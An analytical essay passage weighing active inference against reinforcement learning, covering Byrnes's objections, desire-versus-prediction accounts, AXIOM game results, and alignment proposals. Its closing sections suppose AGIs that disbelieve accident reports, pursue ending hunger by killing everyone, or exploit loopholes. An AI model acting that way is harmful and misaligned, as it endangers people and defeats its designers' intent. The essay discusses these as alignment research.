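Leventov has another reason to prefer active inference, which is that it is more general. He says that RL is a limiting case of active inference, while the reverse is not true. He relies on Barp and colleagues, who set out the relationship in *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents* (2022). If observations reveal the state of the world perfectly, ambiguity is zero and expected free energy consists only of risk:

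$$G(\pi) = D_{KL}[\,q(o|\pi)\,\|\,p(o)\,] = -\mathbb{E}_{q(o|\pi)}[\ln p(o)] - H[q(o|\pi)]$$

Active inference can include a reward *r* by setting the preferred probability of each outcome proportional to $e^{r(o)}$. Up to a constant, minimising *G* then means maximising expected reward plus the entropy of outcomes, which measures how spread out they are. Maximum-entropy RL instead adds the entropy of the agent's actions to expected reward. If ten buttons all open the same door, maximum-entropy RL scores the agent higher for varying which one it presses, even though the entropy of outcomes stays the same.

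Suppose a warm rock gives a reward of 1 and a cool rock gives 0. One path leads to the warm rock for certain, and the other leads to either rock with equal probability. An ordinary reward maximiser always takes the certain path. A maximum-entropy RL agent that weights reward and entropy equally takes it 62% of the time. An active inference agent's preferred distribution is 73% warm and 27% cool. Expected free energy is 0.31 for the certain path and 0.12 for the gamble, so the agent takes the certain path only 45% of the time.

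With rewards five times as large, the figures become 92% for maximum-entropy RL and 86% for active inference, and both approach 100% as rewards grow. So reward maximisation is a limiting case. But Leventov's claim that active inference becomes maximum-entropy RL "exactly" when there is no ambiguity is too strong, because the two agree here only if each plan's outcome is certain. Barp and colleagues group maximum-entropy RL with KL control, a method that penalises divergence from a desired distribution. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) are more careful in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*. They find that active inference is equivalent to KL control in fully observed settings, and that it rewards gathering information, while control as inference, the family of methods that includes maximum-entropy RL, explores only by randomising its actions.

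Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, claim more broadly that any RL agent meeting their assumptions behaves like some active inference agent. The main assumption is that the agent responds deterministically to its environment. Their derivation starts with the probability of the agent's actions and rearranges it into an expected free energy. The "preferences" in the result are the probabilities of what will happen, given the agent's history. So a lizard whose badly trained policy usually leaves it too cold would count as preferring to be too cold. Because the equivalence is so easy to satisfy, we learn little from it about what a brain computes, and the researchers say they don't consider an agent's internal representations.

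*Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) goes in the other direction, deriving a formulation equivalent to active inference from optimal control. Millidge's thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), notes that one can treat either framework as the other with a different objective. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) presents active inference as a form of control as inference in which the designer supplies preferred observations instead of a reward function.

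Jeff Beck told Byrnes that RL and active inference are about equally expressive and that the choice should depend on what one knows. Beck thinks RL suits someone who knows the reward function, and active inference is useful for someone who has only records of behaviour and doesn't know the beliefs or rewards behind it. This seems a better defence than Leventov's, because it gives a practical reason to use the theory. It doesn't apply to the PPO lizard, because we know everything about the lizard by stipulation.

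### Explicit and implicit prediction

Byrnes thinks the language of active inference also hides an important difference between a thermostat and a weather-forecasting supercomputer. The supercomputer makes explicit predictions, and its designers correct the model when these turn out wrong. The thermostat's "prediction" is only implicit in its set point, which stays the same even if the power fails and the room is at 12 °C all night.

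Byrnes alludes to a hairdryer scandal on the prediction market Polymarket to illustrate the cheating that his revised definition excludes. Someone who bets on a warm day and then heats the thermometer makes the reading match their forecast, but they haven't predicted the weather. A thermostat does much the same thing when it turns on a heater to bring the reading up to its set temperature.

In 2023, Leventov complained that Byrnes had not defined his terms, and pointed to a philosophical literature on whether organisms represent the world or merely act as if they did. The revised definition partly addresses this complaint. It can also be applied to active inference models, including two whose agents control well but predict poorly. Baltieri and Buckley's controller "believes" the car is at its target speed even while the wind is slowing it down. In a related simulation in *Nonmodular architectures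 of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019), the agent moves a block to its target although its estimates of the block's position and velocity are very inaccurate.

Some defenders would accept this. *A tale of two densities* argues that a generative model functions as a control system that keeps the organism in states it can survive. Byrnes worries that if "prediction" also covers this kind of control, people will forget that the cortex, unlike a thermostat, can build detailed predictive models and consult them when planning.

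Byrnes also objects, more briefly, that using an animal's "model" to describe both what evolution gave it and what it learned blurs the difference. For example, evolution may have fixed the temperature a lizard seeks, while the lizard learned where the warm rocks are. The objection is based on a note he made while reading a book by Mark Solms, and he doesn't know how common this is. Leventov replied that good work on evolutionary learning under the FEP had begun to appear only in 2022. Some authors do distinguish the two. Baltieri and Buckley, for instance, say that active inference treats an agent's knowledge of how its actions affect its senses as innate and acquired over evolutionary time.

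### Why a failed action teaches less than a failed prediction

Active inference uses one quantity both for updating beliefs to fit the world and for acting to make the world fit those beliefs. Byrnes argues that the brain can't use the same algorithm for both. When someone expects a ball to bounce and it doesn't, they immediately see what they should have predicted, in every detail of the scene. When a lizard goes left and gets cold, it learns that left was bad but not which other direction would have been best. It has to try them to find out, which is why reinforcement learning algorithms have to balance exploring against exploiting what they know.

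Byrnes treats actor-critic RL as a complication. In this kind of RL, a "critic" learns to estimate future reward and an "actor" chooses what to do. The critic receives an error signal, so it resembles a predictor. Byrnes replies that the actor still doesn't get one, and that in the human brain the critic is centred on the striatum and the world model on the cortex, so the critic and the world model are separate systems anyway.

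The argument is strongest for learning by trial and error. An agent that already knows how its actions affect its senses can calculate what it should have done, as Baltieri and Buckley's controller does using the one-for-one assumption. A planner with a good world model can also evaluate actions it never took. But both need that knowledge first, and searching through plans is a different computation from correcting a model.

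Leventov agrees that perception and action are almost always implemented separately, but he argues that they are coupled within one animal, so scientists must also model the whole. He compares this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fake images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Someone who studied either network alone would miss how they develop together. He also quotes Anil Seth's view that perception exists to guide action.

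This is a good reason to study the parts together, but not to treat them as one process. In the original form of these networks, one part minimises the quantity that the other maximises, and anyone who missed this would misunderstand the whole network.

### AXIOM against reinforcement learning

Engineers would have a reason to use active inference if it produced better agents, whatever they thought of its vocabulary. Some of the best evidence comes from *AXIOM* (2025), by Conor Heins and colleagues at the company Verses, which describes an agent that learns simple video games from the screen. The agent divides each frame into objects, learns a set of simple motions such as falling and bouncing, and learns which interactions between objects lead to reward. It then predicts the results of possible action sequences and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy, which here combines expected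 reward with a bonus for gaining information. Updating the model and choosing a plan are separate procedures, as Byrnes would expect.

The team compared AXIOM with two RL systems known for learning from little data. BBF learns which actions are valuable without a world model, while DreamerV3 learns one. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn each of ten games. The table gives average total reward over ten runs, including results for AXIOM without the information bonus and without a procedure that merges similar parts of its model.

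| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM, no information bonus | AXIOM, no merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 | −87 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 | −34 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 | −67 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 | 165 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 | 141 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 | 45 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 | 48 |
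| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 | 197 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 | −45 |

AXIOM has a higher average than both BBF and DreamerV3 in six games and ties for the highest in two. The team says AXIOM does at least as well as both in every game, but it has the lowest average of the three in Cross and Drive. It has at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

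Heins and colleagues designed both the games and the agent. The games consist of single-coloured shapes that move along continuous paths and occasionally interact. AXIOM has these assumptions built in, while BBF and DreamerV3 have to learn them from scratch, and those two did improve when given more than 10,000 steps. The team acknowledges engineering the assumptions by hand and leaves harder games such as Minecraft to future work.

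Without merging, AXIOM scores much lower in some games, falling from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt, because the agent no longer generalises well from one part of the screen to another. The merging technique, Bayesian model reduction, comes from Friston and his collaborators, so active inference researchers deserve credit for it. But it simplifies a world model, and an RL agent could use it too.

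The information bonus is the clearest difference between AXIOM's planning and RL, and removing it raises the average score in eight of the ten games. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, though in Cross the score rises from −68 to −7. The team explains that the bonus sends the agent into informative situations that reduce its reward. The bonus helped in Bounce, where the score is 27 with it and 8 without it. Without the bonus, AXIOM plans for reward using a learned world model, as model-based RL does, and it still has a higher average score than both RL systems in nine of the ten games.

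## Wanting, expecting and the goals of a brain-like AGI

People can want things they don't expect, such as winning the lottery, and expect things they don't want, such as a painful hour at the dentist. Byrnes calls this common sense in section 8 of *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, and he thinks it is incompatible with the foundations of active inference. Active inference uses prior preferences in place of goals, so wanting an outcome looks like a way of expecting it. Byrnes says he has never seen anyone deal with the contradiction in a way that made sense to him.

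Section 8 is only a few sentences long. Byrnes added it late, so Leventov and Beck were not replying to it when they defended active inference in 2023. But philosophers and psychologists had already been arguing about the same point for years.

### The dark room problem

An agent that cared only about avoiding surprise could walk into a dark, silent room and stay there. It would predict darkness and be right, at least until it starved. Real animals look for food and novelty, and critics ask how minimising surprise could explain that.

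Proponents usually answer that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) calls the dark-room problem a "misapprehension". People have innate and learned expectations, such as that they won't be dehydrated, and these would make being shut in the dark very surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) points out that a bat's expectations might differ.

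This makes the theory consistent, but the explanation now depends entirely on the prior. If people leave dark rooms because they have a prior against staying in them, we have learned little more than that people don't like dark rooms. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks where such priors come from. Suppose someone reaches for a slice of pizza because their brain hallucinates that they are already reaching for it, then makes the hallucination true. It would be a miraculous coincidence if people mostly hallucinated things that were pleasant or good for them, so something else in the brain must be choosing what to hallucinate. Schwarz thinks that without an independent source of goals, the dark room problem comes back.

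### Desires as stubborn predictions

Defenders of active inference have two accounts of what a desire is, and they often conflate them. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) distinguishes an "optimistic" version from a "preference" version. Byrnes's objection works against the optimistic version.

In that version, a desire is a prediction that resists correction. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, give the example of a body that goes on predicting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine. Because the body doesn't revise this failing prediction, it can remove the error only by finding food. They write that there is "no essential difference" between desires and predictions. They differ in precision, the confidence attached to a prediction. High precision leads to action, while low precision allows the prediction to be revised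 to fit the evidence. A child who sees herself as a maths whiz has a goal, but if she finds out that she isn't very good at maths, she may lower her expectations, and the goal becomes more like a belief.

Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that when someone with an empty hand wants to pick up a mug, a single state can't represent both the hand's actual position and the desired one. Proponents address this by supposing that the brain gives less weight to incoming sensations until the movement is complete. But people can see where their hand is as they reach and correct its path if something unexpected disturbs it, which is hard to do while ignoring the evidence. Precision is also zero-sum, since giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the data that might correct it.

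They also mention drug addiction, where people can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. This is weaker evidence against the optimistic version, because a defender could say that the addict confidently predicts taking the drug, even if they don't expect to enjoy it. That kind of reply is harder to make about the reaching example, because the person has to know where their hand is and where they want it at the same moment.

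Learning new desires is a further problem. Junker and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Colin Klein, in which someone learns that their water is contaminated. On a normal day, the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" must persist even after hours without water, so that it makes the person drink. Yet it must change as soon as they hear about the contamination. One can add an exception for contaminated water, but then every other circumstance that could change what a person wants needs an exception too. If desires are separate from beliefs, the person just stops wanting the tap water.

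### Preferences kept apart from beliefs

The preference version dates from 2015, when Friston and his collaborators introduced expected free energy to score plans. Standard programs of this kind store the agent's beliefs about its surroundings in two matrices, A and B. Matrix A represents what the agent expects to observe in each state of the world, and B represents how its actions change those states. A third matrix, C, holds its preferred outcomes. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red but lives in an entirely blue world. As it explores, it learns to expect blue everywhere, but this learning doesn't change C, so it still prefers red.

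A small calculation shows how such an agent acts. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, write the risk of a plan as the divergence between the outcomes the agent predicts and a separate preference distribution. Suppose an agent in a cold room prefers warmth with probability 0.9. It can tell directly whether the room is warm, and it has nothing left to learn, so risk is the only part of expected free energy that matters. If it does nothing, it predicts a 0.1 chance of warmth, and the divergence is

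$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} + 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = 1.76$$

The table gives this divergence for several plans, along with each plan's expected reward for an agent whose reward is the logarithm of the preferred probability. Lower divergence is better, and so is higher expected reward.

| Plan | Predicted chance of warmth | Divergence | Expected log-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 1.76 | −2.08 |
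| Light a fire with damp wood | 0.2 | 1.36 | −1.86 |
| Light a fire with dry wood | 0.7 | 0.15 | −0.76 |
| Use an unreliable heater | 0.9 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Use a perfect heater | 1.0 | 0.11 | −0.11 |

With dry wood available and no heater, the agent lights the fire while believing that the room is cold. The damp wood is an even clearer answer to Byrnes, because there the agent wants warmth without expecting it. With only damp wood, it expects to stay cold whatever it does, but it still lights the fire because lighting it scores 1.36, which is better than the 1.76 for not lighting it.

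In the last two rows, the agent, like the cat's owner, matches its preferences instead of maximising. It scores the perfect heater worse than the unreliable one because a 100% chance of warmth overshoots the preferred 0.9. The agent rewarded by log-preference would choose the perfect heater, as would most people who were cold.

Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, had already defended active inference along these lines. They say that models of motor control need no desires, whereas models of decision-making contain terms that can easily be identified with what the agent desires and how strongly. They simulated an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons, and they distinguish the drive to seek information, such as what is outside, from the drive to seek reward, such as something the agent prefers and can't get in the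 dark. The simulations show that the equations can represent someone who wants to leave, but they aren't evidence that human brains use those equations.

So the mathematics of the preference version doesn't have the problem Byrnes describes, and people had worked on that problem before he wrote section 8. But proponents' descriptions make his mistake easy to understand. When Friston and his collaborators introduced expected free energy, they defined preferred outcomes as "simply outcomes one expects, a priori, to be realized through behavior". A 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston describes preferences as beliefs about what the agent will do and encounter. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" in this literature means any probability distribution, and that whether a distribution works as a belief or a desire depends on what the rest of the system does with it. In the blue world,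 the agent uses C to choose actions and never corrects it to match what it sees, so C works as a desire even if it is called a belief.

### Where the preferences come from

With this answer, the preference version gives up some of the theory's original appeal, which was that prediction alone would explain the whole mind. Junker and colleagues say that proponents must choose between positing only belief-like states and explaining all of agency. Krupnik (2025) does not accept this choice, and still argues in *Born to act* that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary. Krupnik defines desire as a hierarchy of inferences that starts from the agent's emotional state and ends with its confidence in particular courses of action.

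A separate matrix for preferences also helps only if the agent learns them differently from its expectations. In 2021 simulations by Noor Sajid and colleagues, an agent learned its preferences by Bayesian updating on what it observed, so it came to prefer whatever it met most often. When it ran into obstacles more often than the goal, it learned to seek out obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare this to a visitor in an Italian village who orders at random, notices that they have had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and ends up eating it every night for the rest of their life. The visitor never takes into account which dishes taste better. Over time, an agent like this will expect and prefer the same things, so Byrnes's objection applies to it again.

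The alternative is to let something other than observed frequency set the preferences. According to Torresan and colleagues, researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify them, and people who run active inference agents in RL environments commonly treat the reward signal as the observation the agent prefers. When they compared four preference distributions in a simple grid world, agents with intermediate goals on the way to the final one performed best overall but learned less about how their actions changed the environment. The researchers chose the goals by hand in all four cases. An animal's preferences must have another source, which the equation for risk doesn't identify.

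### Wishful thinking and the source of an AGI's goals

Byrnes does explain where they come from. In his model, reward trains the critic in the striatum but not the world model in the cortex. The critic's estimate of future reward is called a value function, and temporal-difference learning raises or lowers it when things turn out better or worse than it implied. The reward comes from innate circuits, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, that he calls the Steering Subsystem. So a baby doesn't have to learn that pain is bad, but it has to learn that hot stoves cause pain, and it later comes to dislike the thought of touching one.

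Byrnes told Beck that people are only "minimally subject to wishful thinking" because the brain updates beliefs and values in different ways. He would like to find a huge wad of cash in his wallet, but he doesn't keep opening it expecting to see one. If reward trained his model of the world directly, pleasant falsehoods would tend to replace unpleasant facts in it. He thinks FEP proponents usually make this problem worse by merging plans, desires and beliefs. He says much of his own progress came from unlearning ideas he had picked up from Andy Clark's *Surfing Uncertainty*.

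In the cold room, an agent that uses its preference for warmth, 0.9, as its prior probability that the room is warm can misjudge the temperature. Suppose its thermometer reads "low" 10% of the time when the room is warm and 80% of the time when it is cold. After a low reading, the agent would use Bayes' rule and conclude that the room is 53% likely to be warm. With a realistic prior of 0.1, it would put the chance at about 1%. The preference version mostly avoids this error because it doesn't use C to interpret the thermometer reading.

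Byrnes also thinks the separation helps safety researchers find an AGI's goals, which lie in the reward function its designers wrote and the values it learned from that reward. The optimistic version makes this harder. Suppose an AGI's goal is a stubborn prediction that nobody gets hurt, and several accidents happen. The AGI might work to prevent more accidents, but it might also disbelieve the reports or, like the child who gave up on being a maths whiz, come to expect accidents. Its designers would have to get the precision right in every such case. With a separate value function, an AGI can fully believe the reports and still want the accidents to stop.

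This doesn't solve the alignment problem, and Byrnes doesn't say it does. He told Beck that it is unclear how to make an RL-based AGI want to follow human norms. Humans come to want this, often by admiring people and adopting their desires, but he said he couldn't fully explain how this works in the brain.

If its preferences were learned from an innate reward, the preference version would look a lot like Byrnes's own model. It would still have a drive to gather information and a tendency to match distributions, and Byrnes could argue about both on their merits.

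### Proposals to use active inference for alignment

*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* defines the main terms of Leventov's vocabulary for agency, which is meant to fit any AI. In this vocabulary, "goals are just beliefs about the future", rewards are physical constraints that shape those beliefs, and an agent is goal-directed if it believes that it is an agent with goals. Leventov hopes these definitions will clear up long-running confusions about agency, including whether language models have it.

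He has a point that an alignment plan built around reward functions may fail if the first AGI doesn't have one. But his definition of goals merges what an AI expects with what it wants, and that is the distinction an alignment researcher most needs to make. An AI that expects a war is very different from one that wants a war. The preference version can express that difference, and so can ordinary talk of beliefs and desires, which doesn't depend on an AI's architecture either.

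Leventov himself calls active inference "doomed" as a general theory of agency in its current form, because he thinks most minds can't combine all their beliefs into a single coherent probability distribution. A person's answers may depend on context in ways that no such distribution can reproduce. He still expects the theory to remain useful, as Newtonian mechanics has.

*Active Inference* (2026), a paper on assessing agency in AI systems, puts more weight on the separation between beliefs and preferences. It treats prior preferences as what an agent wants and beliefs about hidden states as what the agent takes to be true, and argues that this makes the agent's behaviour easier to interpret. That is plausible for an agent whose designers wrote and labelled a preference matrix. The separation helps much less with a large neural network that learned its goals in training, because most of the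 work of interpreting the network would be finding anything that functions like a preference matrix.

Beck made the most specific proposal. He worries that an AI that maximises a reward for ending world hunger might do so by killing everyone. He would instead record how people make decisions in some area, which gives a distribution over actions and outcomes that people find acceptable, if not ideal. Engineers would then train an agent to match that distribution. To get better outcomes, they could train a second agent to produce a slightly different distribution of outcomes with the same distribution of actions, and repeat the process in small steps.

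The heaters in the table show why matching is attractive. A reward maximiser that already has a 99% chance of warmth still gains something by raising it to 99.9%, and safety researchers worry about how far a powerful AI might go for gains like that. An agent that matches a preference of 0.9 has no reason to go past 0.9. But matching outcomes doesn't limit the methods an agent uses to reach 0.9, which is presumably why Beck includes actions too.

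Byrnes likes the aim of building AIs that act in human-typical ways and can still do human-level research, but he doubts that anyone could collect the data on human behaviour this would require. Most human actions are invisible, such as deciding what to think about or recalling a memory. Even when a movement is visible, it can be hard to tell whether it was deliberate or the person got jostled. And the outcomes people most want from an AGI, such as new inventions, have never happened, so no record of human behaviour contains them. Byrnes also thinks an AI can't learn to understand the world better than humans do without the kind of trial and error RL involves.

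Another difficulty with Beck's second step is deciding how finely to describe the actions. If "sends an email" counts as one action, an agent can send as many emails as a human manager and use them to do something terrible. If the description includes each email's content and recipient, the agent can't do much that people haven't already done, so it has little room to improve on them.

Neither Beck nor Leventov reported any experiment on these ideas. Beck said his proposal was "not guaranteed to work", since some distributions of outcomes may be impossible to reach. Researchers could run a first test without an AGI. They could record people playing a simple game, train one agent to match the players' actions and outcomes and another to maximise the score, and see which agent exploits a loophole that the players left alone.
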